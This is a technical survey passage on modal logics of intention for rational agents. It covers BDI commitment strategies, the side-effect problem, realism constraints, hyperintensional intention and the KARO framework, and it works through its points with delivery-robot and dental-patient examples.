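| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| AI1 | GOAL(α) → BEL(α) | The agent believes that its goals are open to it |
| AI2 | INTEND(α) → GOAL(α) | The agent intends only what is among its goals |
| AI3 | INTEND(does(e)) → does(e) | The agent attempts any basic action that it intends to do next |
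| AI4 | INTEND(φ) → BEL(INTEND(φ)) | The agent believes that it has the intentions it has |
| AI5 | GOAL(φ) → BEL(GOAL(φ)) | The agent believes that it has the goals it has |
| AI6 | INTEND(φ) → GOAL(INTEND(φ)) | The agent has the goal of having its intentions |
| AI7 | done(e) → BEL(done(e)) | The agent notices every basic event, though perhaps not whether it succeeded |
| AI8 | INTEND(φ) → AF ¬INTEND(φ) | The agent eventually drops every intention |

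The restriction on α follows from the pruning. If a goal world contains a path to the laboratory, so does the belief world it came from, because pruning never adds a path. GOAL(EF *delivered*) therefore implies BEL(EF *delivered*). The same inference fails for A, because pruning may have removed the branch to the dock and left only paths to the laboratory. So α cannot contain A, or a negated E, except inside an attitude. A robot with the goal AF *delivered* believes it can deliver the parcel, but it need not believe that it will.

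This class of formulas includes facts about the present. By AI1 and AI2, a robot that has INTEND(*delivered*) already believes that the parcel has arrived. An intention about the future therefore has to contain a temporal operator, as in INTEND(AF *delivered*).

Meyer and colleagues find AI3 rather strict, since an agent might reasonably postpone what it intends to do. But AI3 applies only to an intention to act at the next moment, does(e), and an agent that means to act later instead has the intention AF done(e). A more awkward case is a robot at a junction whose intention worlds still contain both corridors. It intends neither turn, so AI3 doesn't prescribe an action. Rao and Georgeff suggest either counting deliberation as an action or having the agent pick an option arbitrarily.

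The condition that Rao and Georgeff give for AI4 contains a misprint. As printed, it makes every intention world accessible by belief from every belief world. Because the belief relation is transitive, every intention world would then be a belief world, and the agent would intend everything it believes, which the logic should avoid. The correct condition is that any world accessible by intention from a belief world is also accessible by intention from the actual world.

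AI8 also needs a correction. It requires the agent to stop intending whatever it intends, but the agent intends every logical truth in every situation, so it never stops intending, for example, that the door be open or not open. Rao and Georgeff suggest limiting AI8 to formulas about actions because an agent may want to maintain something indefinitely, such as a charged battery. This limit also removes the contradiction, as long as no logical truth counts as a formula about actions.

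### Three commitment strategies

None of the eight axioms determines when the agent may drop an intention. Rao and Georgeff offer three further axioms for this, and a designer picks one. These axioms use a weak "until", so the agent may also keep the intention forever.

- Blind commitment: INTEND(AFφ) → A(INTEND(AFφ) U BEL(φ)). The agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has achieved φ.
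- Single-minded commitment: INTEND(AFφ) → A(INTEND(AFφ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(EFφ))). The agent may also drop the intention when it no longer believes that φ is possible.
- Open-minded commitment: INTEND(AFφ) → A(INTEND(AFφ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(EFφ))). The agent may also drop the intention when φ is no longer among its goals.

Imagine three robots, one for each strategy, that set out at 11:45 with the same intention, AF *delivered*.

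| Time | Event | Blind robot | Single-minded robot | Open-minded robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:50 | A trolley blocks the corridor | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention |
| 11:52 | The laboratory cancels its order | Keeps the goal and the intention | Keeps the goal and the intention | Drops the goal and the intention |
| 11:55 | A burst pipe destroys the parcel | Still believes that delivery is possible and keeps the intention | Believes that delivery is impossible and drops the intention | Has already gone to the dock |

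Under the other axioms, the single-minded robot must keep its goal at 11:52 and the blind robot must keep its belief at 11:55. A robot that intends AF *delivered* also intends EF *delivered*, so by AI2 it has EF *delivered* as a goal, and by AI1 it believes EF *delivered*. While it must keep the intention, it can't drop the goal or the belief. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes the strategies in the same way. A blindly committed agent denies any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments, a single-minded agent allows changes in its beliefs, and an open-minded agent allows changes in both.

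Blind commitment is therefore a bad strategy for almost any robot, since it makes the robot's beliefs about the parcel depend on what it has decided to do with the parcel. AI8 makes this worse because it requires the robot to drop its intention eventually, and a blindly committed robot may do so only when it believes that it has delivered the parcel. So it must end up believing that it has delivered a parcel that no longer exists.

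Single-minded commitment can be sensible. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air traffic system that was undergoing trials with live radar data at Sydney airport in 1995. One of its agents calculates the best landing sequence and commits to it single-mindedly, keeping to it until it believes that all the aircraft have landed in that order or no longer believes that the next aircraft can land at its assigned time. Classical decision theory would require recalculating the whole sequence whenever the wind changed, even if every aircraft could still arrive on time.

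Open-minded commitment suits Joe, who wanted to go to Mars until he thought about the training. Once going to Mars is no longer his goal, he may drop the intention. An agent can also mix strategies, for example by being open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means. It can then change its mind about where to go, but it doesn't keep reconsidering the route.

### Whether committed agents succeed

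Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent that intends AFφ will inevitably come to believe φ. AI8 prevents the agent from keeping the intention forever, and the commitment axiom prevents it from dropping the intention before it believes φ. The same result holds for a single-minded agent that goes on believing φ possible until it believes φ, and for an open-minded agent that keeps φ as a goal until then. If the agent's beliefs are also true, it achieves φ.

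Singh's objection to Cohen and Levesque's theorem applies here too, because the agent doesn't have to do anything. Rao and Georgeff themselves point out that the proofs don't use AI3, so the result is the same whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

They therefore add a theorem about a single-minded agent that performs an intended action at every moment and, as it acts, keeps its belief that φ is still to come. Such an agent also comes to believe φ. But nothing in the theorem connects the actions with φ. Suppose the robot intends to deliver the parcel, spends every moment intentionally charging its battery, and goes on believing that delivery is possible. It meets the conditions, so by the theorem it will come to believe that it has delivered the parcel. The proof still relies on AI8, as Cohen and Levesque's relied on *No infinite persistence*. The theorem would need a premise about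 the agent choosing actions that lead to φ.

### What a primitive operator gains and costs

Rao and Georgeff give Bratman's view that intentions don't reduce to beliefs and desires as one reason for a primitive operator. Their more practical reason is that a primitive operator separates having an intention from keeping it. If the definition of intention includes a rule for dropping intentions, only agents that follow the rule can have them. With a primitive operator, the blind, single-minded and open-minded robots all have intentions in the same sense. The robot that loses its goals to a software fault at 11:55 also has an intention at 11:45, but it isn't single-minded.

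A primitive intention operator says little about what an intention is, and much of what a definition would explain has to be assumed. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the definition of intention and the realism constraint together imply that an agent that intends something doesn't believe that it will fail. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, as Meyer and colleagues note, the eight axioms aren't valid until one adds further conditions on the models. By itself, INTEND obeys the same K and D axioms as GOAL, and the eight axioms allow an agent's intentions to be exactly its goals.

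This reply is fair, but it applies better to some axioms than to others. Deliberation gives an independent reason for the pruning behind AI1 and AI2, since Phil's intention worlds are what remains of his goal worlds after he has chosen. AI3 and the commitment axioms have no such justification. Cohen and Levesque also needed assumptions beyond their definition, including the one that implied that snow would fall in July.

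By 1995 Rao and Georgeff had given up looking for one correct set of axioms. *BDI Agents* describes twelve systems, which differ in how the sets of accessible worlds overlap and in which worlds are sub-worlds of others, and leaves the designer to choose one for the application. This flexibility is useful for building agents, but less satisfying as a theory of intention because it doesn't settle which of the systems describe intention.

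### A 2025 logic with a claim to completeness

An axiom system is complete if it proves every formula that is true in all the models. Rao and Georgeff did not address completeness. Cao (2025), in *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents*, claims completeness for BPICTL, a logic with operators for belief (B), preference (P) and intention (I). Its time operators come from CTL (computation tree logic), where each X, F, G or U directly follows an A or an E. The logic defines desire from preference and belief, so that an agent desires φ if it prefers φ and believes that φ is false.

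Belief has an accessibility relation, as before, but preference and intention have a neighbourhood semantics. Each state s comes with a collection of sets of states, and Iφ is true at s if the set of all states where φ is true belongs to that collection. An agent can then intend φ without intending everything that follows from φ. The main axiom for intention is:

Iφ → (Pφ ∧ B¬φ ∧ B EFφ)

An agent that intends something prefers it, believes it is false now and believes it may come true. In this logic no agent can intend a logical truth, because no agent believes that a logical truth is false. Iφ also differs in meaning from INTEND(φ). When φ is a plain fact, an agent that intends φ in Rao and Georgeff's logic believes φ is already true, while in Cao's logic it believes φ is false. Cao calls BDI logic a sublogic of BPICTL, but given these differences, that can't be right for the 1991 version.

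New axioms also link belief to time. One is B AXφ → B AX Bφ, which means that if the agent believes φ will hold at the next moment, it believes that it will then believe φ. This is reasonable for a robot with a reliable memory, but not for one that expects someone to erase its memory.

The completeness theorem covers belief, preference, intention and the CTL operators, but not the 1991 logic's quantifiers or its successful and failed events. BPICTL also has no commitment axioms. Its language can express the three commitment strategies, but the theorem wouldn't apply to a system that included them as axioms.

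The proof also has gaps. Cao states the theorem for any set of premises, including infinite ones, but it can hold at most for finite sets. A counterexample is the infinite set of premises that the robot can eventually deliver the parcel, that it hasn't delivered it now, that it can't have delivered it after one step, after two steps, and so on for every number. These premises can't all be true together, but any finite selection of them can, so no proof derives a contradiction from them, because a proof can use only finitely many premises. Cao also lists as axioms two temporal principles that are sound only as rules, because they need an equivalence to hold in every state, not just the present one.

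A more serious problem is that two of the axioms together make intention impossible. Besides the main axiom for intention, BPICTL has an axiom allowing substitution:

(B(φ ↔ ψ) ∧ Iφ) → Iψ

Suppose the robot intends *delivered*. By the main axiom, it believes that the parcel hasn't been delivered. It also believes that the building isn't on fire. Since it believes that *delivered* and "the building is on fire" are both false, it believes that they have the same truth value, so by the substitution axiom it intends the building to be on fire. The robot also believes that any contradiction is false, so by the same reasoning it intends a contradiction, and by the main axiom it believes that the contradiction may come true. This is impossible, because its beliefs are consistent and include every logical truth, including that no contradiction ever comes true. So no agent in BPICTL can intend anything.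 A similar argument rules out desires, and the one example model that Cao gives has no intentions in any state.

The substitution axiom is the natural one to change. If it required B AG(φ ↔ ψ), meaning that the agent believes φ and ψ have the same truth value at every moment of every possible future, this argument would fail. The robot believes that it can deliver the parcel without setting the building on fire, so it could intend the delivery without intending the fire. This change would require redoing the completeness proof.

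## Whether an agent intends the side effects it foresees

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. She expects pain but doesn't intend it. The pain plays none of the three roles that Bratman gives to intentions. She isn't looking for a way to make the filling hurt. She wouldn't reject an anaesthetic on the grounds that it would prevent the pain, and if the filling turned out to be painless, she wouldn't go back and try again. She can still take the pain into account, and Rao and Georgeff point out that she might bring a strong painkiller.

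The side-effect problem is that in many logics of intention, she intends the pain anyway. Fasli (2001), in *Heterogeneous BDI Agents I*, gives the example of an agent that intends to bomb a weapons factory and believes that this will kill the children in a nearby school. In a logic with the side-effect problem, the agent intends to kill the children, just like an agent that bombs the factory because the school is there.

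### Where the problem comes from

Let *filled* mean that the tooth has its filling, and *pain* that the drilling has hurt the patient. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the unwanted conclusion takes five steps:

1. Having the tooth filled is her goal, so *filled* comes true in every world that fits her goals.
2. She believes that fillings always hurt, so in every world that fits her beliefs, *pain* is true whenever *filled* is.
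3. By the realism constraint, every world that fits her goals also fits her beliefs, so *pain* is true whenever *filled* is in her goal worlds too.
4. *pain* therefore comes true in every world that fits her goals.
5. By the box rule, whatever comes true in all of those worlds is a goal, so the pain is her goal.

Cohen and Levesque accept this argument but deny that such a goal has to be an intention. Rao and Georgeff drop the realism constraint in step 3. A logic from 2025 omits the box rule in step 5.

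### Three closure principles

The argument relies on a closure principle, which says that an agent with one intention must also have certain others. With Int for "intends", three such principles are easy to confuse:

- Closure under logical validity: if φ → ψ is a logical truth, then Int φ → Int ψ.
- Closure under belief: (Int φ ∧ Bel(φ → ψ)) → Int ψ.
- Closure under believed necessity: (Int φ ∧ Bel AG(φ → ψ)) → Int ψ.

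Closure under belief is the strongest of the three. It implies the other two because an agent believes every logical truth, and an agent that believes an implication holds always and on every path also believes that it holds now. The patient's case concerns believed necessity, because she believes that fillings hurt whenever and however they are done.

Meyer and colleagues use the dentist example to illustrate that closure under belief fails in Cohen and Levesque's logic. This failure is not evidence that the logic handles the pain correctly, because the principle could hardly hold there. In that logic, an agent that intends φ believes that φ is currently false, and an implication with a false first part is true. The patient believes that her tooth has no filling yet, so she believes *filled* → ψ for any ψ. Closure under belief would therefore make her intend everything.

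### Side effects as goals that don't persist

Cohen and Levesque claim that their agents need not intend every side effect they foresee, because an intention must be a persistent goal. An agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never will.

Suppose that on Monday the patient books a filling for Wednesday. By the argument above, she has the goal of pain. On Tuesday she reads about an anaesthetic that sometimes works. Some worlds with a painless filling now fit her beliefs, and she chooses those. She has dropped the goal of pain without believing that the drilling has hurt her or that it never will. The goal wasn't persistent, so on Monday she didn't intend the pain.

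Rao and Georgeff object that this only works if the patient's belief changes. If she goes on believing, until she has the filling, that it will hurt, she keeps the goal of pain until she believes that the pain has come, as a persistent goal requires. Requiring an intention to involve the agent's own action doesn't help, because the same visit to the dentist leads to both the filling and the pain.

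Even a change of belief may not be enough to show that she did not intend the pain. Suppose the article convinces her that the anaesthetic always works. She drops the goal of pain, but she now believes the drilling will never hurt her, which is one of the two permitted reasons for dropping a persistent goal. The definition therefore implies that she intended the pain on Monday. It gives the right answer only if she becomes unsure whether the drilling will hurt.

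### Extra goal worlds

Rao and Georgeff keep the pain out of her intentions with goal worlds that aren't pruned versions of any belief world.

Suppose that only one world fits the patient's beliefs, and that fillings always hurt in it. Pruning that world gives a goal world, and pruning the goal world gives an intention world where she has a painful filling on every path. Suppose there is also a second goal world, with its own intention world, where she has a painless filling on every path. She intends AF *filled* because it is true in both intention worlds, but she doesn't intend AF *pain* because it is false in the second. Her beliefs are the same as before, and the result doesn't depend on whether they ever change.

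This approach is weak because nothing determines which extra worlds an agent has. Suppose the patient also believes that she must open her mouth for a dentist to fill her tooth. Opening her mouth is a means to the filling, so she ought to intend it. But an extra goal world where the dentist fills the tooth while her mouth is shut would remove that intention too. A designer who wants the agent to intend the means but not the side effects has to know which is which before choosing the worlds.

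### Three realism constraints

Rao and Georgeff considered other ways of relating an agent's attitudes, and Fasli compares three of them as relations between plain sets of worlds. Let B, D and I be the sets of worlds that fit the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Fasli leaves out the temporal operators, so "intends φ → believes φ" here means that an agent that intends φ believes φ to be achievable. The larger a set of worlds is, the fewer formulas are true in every world in it, so an agent with more intention worlds intends less.

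| Constraint | Relation between the sets | Must the agent believe that what it intends is achievable? | Must it intend the side effects it foresees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong realism | B ⊆ D ⊆ I | Yes | No |
| Realism | I ⊆ D ⊆ B | No | Yes |
| Weak realism | Any two of B, D and I have a world in common | No | No |

The third column matters because of what Bratman calls the asymmetry thesis. It is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one won't do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that one will. Fasli lists nine principles of this kind, covering every pairing of belief, desire and intention. In *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*, Bordini and Moreira checked which of the nine hold for AgentSpeak(L), a programming language for BDI agents.

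All three constraints satisfy the first half of the thesis, since under each of them at least one world fits both the agent's intentions and its beliefs. They differ over the second half. Suppose the patient doesn't know whether her tooth is too decayed to fill, so that in some of the worlds that fit her beliefs she can't have a filling. Under strong realism these are also intention worlds, so she can't intend to have a filling. She can intend it under realism, which lets her intention worlds exclude these worlds, and under weak realism, which requires only that at least one intention world fit her beliefs.

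Strong realism therefore describes a cautious agent. Fasli thinks this suits an air traffic controller but not an agent that trades on the stock exchange, which has to take risks. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) acknowledge that their own logic solves all the side-effect problems but captures only a weak form of the asymmetry thesis, while Cohen and Levesque's captures some aspects of the thesis faithfully but leaves some side-effect problems unsolved.

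Branching time also weakens the first half of the thesis. Suppose the patient believes she could go to the dentist but is sure she will lose her nerve at the door. According to Bratman, she can't rationally intend to go. But Rao and Georgeff don't mark any branch of their trees as the one that will actually happen, so their language can express that she believes she can't go but not that she believes she won't. Cohen and Levesque can express the second belief because each of their worlds has a single future.

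Weak realism seems the best of the three because it satisfies all nine principles and doesn't force side effects on the agent. However, it is too weak if D represents goals instead of desires. For example, it allows the patient to intend to be at the dentist at noon and have the goal of being at the station at noon, while believing that she can't do both.

| World | At the dentist at noon | At the station at noon | Fits her |
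|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Yes | No | Beliefs and intentions |
| w₂ | No | Yes | Beliefs and goals |
| w₃ | Yes | Yes | Goals and intentions |

Any two of the sets have a world in common, so weak realism allows this combination, which the filter on options should exclude. One of Fasli's four constraints for "bold" agents avoids the problem by requiring every desire world to be an intention world and at least one desire world to fit the agent's beliefs. (Fasli's prose states the inclusion in reverse, but the axiom that an agent desires what it intends requires this direction.) Some world then fits all three attitudes, and the agent still needn't intend the side effects it foresees.

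### Equivalent sentences

All of these logics interpret intention with sets of worlds, so an agent still intends some logical consequences of what it intends. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, intention is closed under logical validity, so if the patient intends to have a filling, she also intends to have a filling or fall down the stairs. Cohen and Levesque's logic avoids some of these consequences, because an agent can't have an achievement goal that it believes is already true. For example, a patient who intends to be both insured and free of toothache doesn't intend to be insured if she believes she already is.

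Neither logic can distinguish logically equivalent sentences, because such sentences are true in exactly the same worlds. Rao and Georgeff suggest minimal models, the neighbourhood semantics that Cao later used, as a partial remedy for logical omniscience. Minimal models remove closure under validity, but they still work with sets of worlds and so treat equivalent sentences alike.

Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that this closure is still too strong. In one of their examples, a citizen intends to pay her taxes and knows that the monarch always spends them on official ceremonies. Given this custom, "her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies" are equivalent, but she intends only the first. In another, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. He intends to have a 50% chance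 of keeping his teeth, but not to have a 50% chance of losing them.

The tax example isn't a problem for Rao and Georgeff, who could add a world where the monarch spends the money on roads. The teeth example is harder, since no possible world gives him a 50% chance of keeping his teeth without a 50% chance of losing them. But one could reply, consistently with the asymmetry thesis, that he intends to keep his teeth and believes he has a 50% chance of succeeding.

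Khaitovich and Özgün's third example targets a theory by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein, who treat an intention as an answer to the question of what to do. Their theory divides the possible worlds into cells, one for each option. An agent intends φ only if φ is true in all the worlds where it carries out its intentions, and only if its options settle whether φ. The patient with the tooth has one cell for having the filling and another for not having it. The second cell includes worlds where the dentist starts drilling and gives up halfway, as well as worlds where nobody drills. Her options therefore don't settle whether the drilling hurts her, so she doesn't intend the pain.

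In the example, a railway station has two platforms, with one train an hour from each, and a clerk has a pile of 48 tickets. A customer asks for train (2;13). The clerk knows that it leaves platform 2 at 13:00 but is looking only for the number. Each ticket is an option, and 24 of them are for platform 2, so each option settles whether the customer gets a platform 2 ticket. On Beddor and Goldstein's theory, the clerk intends the customer to get a platform 2 ticket. Khaitovich and Özgün think that the clerk doesn't, because the platform has nothing to do with the problem the clerk is solving.

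### Intentions as solutions to a problem

Khaitovich and Özgün therefore make the decision problem a separate part of the model. Their logic is hyperintensional, which means that replacing a sentence with a necessarily equivalent one can change whether the agent intends it. A model has these parts:

- a set of worlds, and for each world w a non-empty set R(w) of worlds where the agent's intentions at w are satisfied;
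- a set of decision problems, any of which can combine into larger ones;
- a function f, where f(w) is the problem that the agent is solving at w;
- a function s, where s(p) is the set of problems that bringing about p would at least partly solve.

Whatever partly solves a problem also partly solves any larger problem that contains it. A sentence and its negation belong to the same problems, since bringing about either one settles the same issue. Further rules extend s to "and" and "or". Together, the rules mean that a formula belongs to a problem exactly when every atomic sentence in it does. The truth condition for intention is:

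M, w ⊨ Iα if and only if α is true at every world in R(w) and f(w) ∈ s(α).

The first half is the old box rule, and the second half is new. Suppose the patient is deciding whether to have a filling, and *filled* belongs to this problem but *pain* doesn't. Every world in R(w) contains both the filling and the pain, but she intends only the filling. She would still intend only the filling if *filled* and *pain* were true in exactly the same worlds.

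The logic has another operator, ⊞, where ⊞φ means that φ is true at every world. Depending on the example, Khaitovich and Özgün read it as "it is a priori that φ" or "the agent knows that φ". The main axioms are:

- Consistency: Iφ → ¬I¬φ.
- Agglomeration: (Iφ ∧ Iψ) ↔ I(φ ∧ ψ).
- Restricted closure: ⊞(ψ → φ) → ((Iψ ∧ Iφ̄) → Iφ).

Here φ̄ is the conjunction of p ∨ ¬p for every atomic sentence p in φ. Since this is a tautology and so true everywhere, Iφ̄ means only that φ belongs to the agent's problem. An agent therefore intends a necessary consequence of its intentions if that consequence belongs to the problem it is solving. Khaitovich and Özgün prove that their full set of axioms is sound and strongly complete, so whatever follows from a set of premises, even an infinite set, can be proved from those premises.

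These axioms give a better reason than the examples do to abandon closure under logical equivalence. The sentence *filled* is equivalent to *filled* ∧ (*pain* ∨ ¬*pain*). If the patient had to intend the second because she intends the first, then by agglomeration she would intend *pain* ∨ ¬*pain*. The pain would then belong to her problem, and by restricted closure she would intend it. So a logic with these axioms can solve the side-effect problem only if it distinguishes logically equivalent sentences.

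The table shows which closure principles hold in each logic.

| Logic | Logical validity | Belief | Believed necessity | Logical equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque, goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohen and Levesque, intentions | No | No | Not in general, but a lasting belief can force it | Yes |
| Rao and Georgeff, intentions | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Weak realism, intentions | Yes | No | No | Yes |
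| Khaitovich and Özgün, intentions | No | No belief operator | No, with ⊞ for believed necessity | No |

### What the finer logic leaves out

The lack of a belief operator is a real limitation. In the original example, the patient believes that fillings hurt, and she may be wrong. But ⊞φ implies φ, so the logic can represent her belief only if it is true. It also can't express the asymmetry thesis, which relates intention to belief. It has no temporal operators, so it can't express how long she keeps an intention, and it doesn't allow intentions about intentions. Agglomeration is also controversial, because it seems to push an agent towards one enormous intention that combines all the others.

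A more basic difficulty is deciding what belongs to an agent's problem. Suppose the patient is deciding whether to have the filling and how to avoid the pain. Avoiding the pain belongs to her problem, and so does the pain, because a sentence and its negation belong to the same problems. She then learns that no anaesthetic works on her, and goes ahead anyway. If her problem is still the same, restricted closure implies that she intends the pain, even though a patient who never thought about avoiding it wouldn't intend it.

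Khaitovich and Özgün could reply that her problem has changed. They hold that people can intend only what they believe they control, and she now knows that she can't have the filling without the pain. This is reasonable, but f only assigns a problem to each world, and nothing in the logic changes the problem when she loses control over the pain. Khaitovich and Özgün leave a formal account of control for future work.

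## Goals and commitments built on what an agent can do

In the mid-1990s, Bernd van Linder, Wiebe van der Hoek and John-Jules Meyer developed a logic that starts with what an agent can do and uses this to define goals and intentions. They called it KARO, for knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities. Cohen and Levesque's logic and Rao and Georgeff's both start with time, and neither has an operator for knowing how to do something.

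### Actions, abilities and opportunities

KARO extends dynamic logic, which computer scientists first used for reasoning about programs. For any action α, dynamic logic has two operators:

- [α]φ means that φ holds after every way of carrying out α.
- ⟨α⟩φ means that there is a way of carrying out α after which φ holds.

Actions combine into plans, so a formula can contain a whole plan. Sequences α; β and tests φ? work as in Cohen and Levesque's logic. The plan α + β is a choice between α and β, and α* repeats α any finite number of times. For example, "if φ then α else β" is (φ?; α) + (¬φ?; β).

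KARO also divides the everyday word "can" into ability and opportunity. A robot without a gripper lacks the ability to hand over a parcel, even if someone is there to take it. If the robot has a gripper but is locked out of the laboratory, it has the ability but not the opportunity. Able α is true if α is on the model's list of actions the agent is able to do. The agent has the opportunity to do α if ⟨α⟩⊤ is true, where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true.

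With K for knowledge and D for desire, the remaining definitions form a chain:

- Practical possibility: Prac(α, φ) = Able α ∧ ⟨α⟩φ. The agent is able to do α, and doing it can lead to φ.
- Can: Can(α, φ) = K Prac(α, φ). The agent knows that it has this practical possibility.
- Realisability: Real φ is true if Prac(α, φ) holds for some finite sequence α of basic actions.
- Goal: Goal φ = Dφ ∧ ¬φ ∧ Real φ. The agent desires φ, which is not yet true but is realisable.
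- Possible intention: PInt(α, φ) = Can(α, φ) ∧ K Goal φ. The agent can reach φ by doing α, and knows that φ is one of its goals.

Meyer and colleagues mention that a goal should perhaps also be something the agent has selected from its desires, but they omit this condition for simplicity. The logic needs it because desire follows the box rule, so a robot that desires a charged battery also desires that it either have a charged battery or be at the foot of the stairs. Suppose the robot knows that neither is true yet and that it can throw itself down the stairs. It knows that "charged or at the foot of the stairs" is desired, false and realisable, so it possibly intends to throw itself down the stairs. Similarly, one unmet desire can turn almost any plan into a possible intention. A selection condition prevents this if the selected desires form a plain list that isn't closed under logical consequence.

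### The agenda

A possible intention is only a candidate for commitment. An agent commits to a plan by putting it on its agenda, the list of actions it is committed to, and Com α is true if α is on the agenda. KARO treats changes to the agenda as actions too. The action commit α adds α to the agenda, and succeeds only if the agent possibly intends α with some result. The action uncommit α removes α, and the agent is able to do this only if it no longer possibly intends α with any result. There is also an action for revising beliefs. Since these actions change the agent rather than its environment, an action in KARO can lead to a different model as well as a different world.

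The delivery robot has *delivered* among its selected desires. Its plan has two basic actions, *ride* (take the lift to the laboratory's floor) and *hand* (hand over the parcel). The robot has the ability and the opportunity to do both, and it knows this.

| Action | Result | Agenda afterwards | Able to drop the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | The robot possibly intends *ride; hand* with the result *delivered* | Empty | There is nothing to drop |
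| commit (*ride; hand*) | The robot commits to the plan, and so to its first step | *ride; hand* | No |
| *ride* | It reaches the laboratory's floor | *hand* | No |
| *hand* | The parcel is delivered | Empty | There is nothing to drop |

The agenda after *ride* follows from a principle that Meyer and colleagues list:

Com(α; β) → (Com α ∧ K[α]Com β)

An agent committed to a sequence of actions is committed to its first part, and knows that after doing that part it will be committed to the rest.

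Suppose instead that the gripper breaks on the way up and the robot notices. It no longer knows that it can hand over the parcel, so it becomes able to uncommit, and it knows that it can. The same happens if the laboratory cancels its order and the robot stops desiring the delivery. The rule is therefore close to open-minded commitment. It lets Joe abandon his trip to Mars when he stops wanting to go, but doesn't require him to.

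Until then, a robot committed to α has the opportunity to uncommit but not the ability. This is an odd use of "ability", because the robot is working properly. KARO treats a rule of rationality as a limit on what the agent is able to do.

### What becomes easier to state

Suppose a door has a keypad, the code is either 17 or 71, and one wrong entry locks the door for the day. In every situation the robot considers possible, some action opens the door, so it knows that an open door is realisable. But it doesn't know which code will work, so it doesn't have Can(α, *open*) for either entry. It can therefore have an open door as a goal without having a possible intention to enter either code. The earlier logics can't draw this distinction without a way to relate the agent's knowledge to particular actions.

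An agent may have a conditional plan without knowing which branch to follow. Consider the plan "if the code is 17, enter 17, and otherwise enter 71", which gives the right entry in every situation the robot considers possible. If being able to do a conditional plan only means being able to do the branch that applies, the robot "can" open the door with this plan, even though it doesn't know which number to enter. Under the stricter principles for the agenda, the robot becomes committed to one branch only when it knows whether the test is true, so it could commit to the plan and never have a first step to take. A designer can avoid this by testing only what the robot knows. The plan "if you know that the code is 17, enter 17, and otherwise enter 71" fails by itself, but works once a technician has told the robot the code.

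KARO also distinguishes means from side effects, which Rao and Georgeff's extra goal worlds could do only with the designer's help. If the patient commits to a plan of opening her mouth and then having the filling, she is committed to opening her mouth because it is the first part of the plan. She knows that the plan will hurt, but the pain isn't one of her goals because she doesn't desire it. KARO makes this distinction only if the designer describes the means as actions in the plan.

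An agent can also notice when a plan is going badly. Suppose it believed that φ would hold after the first part of its plan. It has now done that part and believes that φ is false, but it is still committed to the rest. Meyer and colleagues use this as the condition for an agent to become sad. The condition makes precise Bratman's point that agents track their progress.

### What becomes harder

Knowledge is a demanding requirement for intention. If the lift has broken down but the robot still believes that it works, the robot doesn't know that its plan can succeed, because nobody can know something false. The delivery is therefore not a possible intention for the robot, and any attempt to commit to it fails. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the robot could still intend the delivery. Replacing K with belief in the definitions of Can and possible intention would remove this restriction.

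The definitions also treat uncertain plans crudely. If buying a lottery ticket can have several outcomes, ⟨*buy*⟩*win* is true however small the chance of winning. Someone who wants to win and knows that the ticket might win then has a possible intention to win by buying it. But if each action has a single outcome in each world, a possible intention requires certainty that the plan will succeed.

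Bratman's filter on options is also missing, at least from the conditions that Meyer and colleagues give. Suppose the robot has enough charge for only one trip, either to deliver a parcel or to fetch the post. It possibly intends each trip. Committing to one changes only the agenda, so the robot still possibly intends the other and can add that to the agenda as well. To prevent this, the rule for committing would have to check the new plan against those already on the agenda.

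Persistence over time is the largest difference from the temporal logics. KARO can state that an agent is unable to drop a plan now. With finitely many actions a₁, …, aₙ, it can also state that the agent keeps the plan until ψ is true:

[(¬ψ?; (a₁ + … + aₙ))*](Com α ∨ ψ)

After any sequence of actions during which ψ has stayed false, either α is still on the agenda or ψ has just become true. This is a weak "until", like the one in Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies. But dynamic logic of this kind has no formula for AFφ, which means that φ eventually comes about whatever happens. KARO therefore can't express the requirement that an agent eventually drop each intention, or the conclusion that a committed agent eventually succeeds.

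Meyer, who helped to create KARO, and his colleagues see an advantage here, because a program can check an ability more easily than an endless future. They cite a comparison by Hindriks and colleagues, which found that Cohen and Levesque's logic almost perfectly matched GOAL, a programming language for agents, except that GOAL could not express persistence. The advantage is real but depends on the selection condition, which gives the robot a list of formulas to check before it can uncommit. Otherwise, it would have to rule out infinitely many formulas φ as purposes of its plan.

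### Trying and succeeding

KARO does not guarantee that a committed agent will act. Its formulas [α]φ and ⟨α⟩φ describe what would or could follow from α, while Cohen and Levesque's HAPPENS describes what actually occurs next. Adding the principle that an agent does whatever it chooses to do now would be too strong, because a robot can choose to push a door open and find that somebody has locked it.

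Lorini and Herzig, in *A logic of intention and attempt* (2008), therefore separate trying from succeeding. Let TRY x a mean that x is about to try to do a. In their 2009 course, Herzig and Lorini give two axioms that link trying to choice, which are as follows with Cohen and Levesque's GOAL as the choice operator:

- TRY x a → GOAL x (TRY x a)
- ¬TRY x a → GOAL x ¬(TRY x a)

The axioms are that an agent that tries to do something has chosen to try, and that an agent that doesn't try has chosen not to. Choices are consistent, so an agent that has chosen to try can't also have chosen not to. It follows that an agent tries exactly when it has chosen to. Herzig and Lorini state a stronger result, that trying with φ true afterwards is equivalent to choosing to try with φ true afterwards. This doesn't follow from the axioms, because a robot may push a door just before it starts to rain without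 having chosen the rain.

The link from trying to succeeding is a principle that Meyer and colleagues summarize as "can and attempts implies does". If POSS x a means that a is possible for x, the principle is:

(POSS x a ∧ TRY x a) → HAPPENS x a

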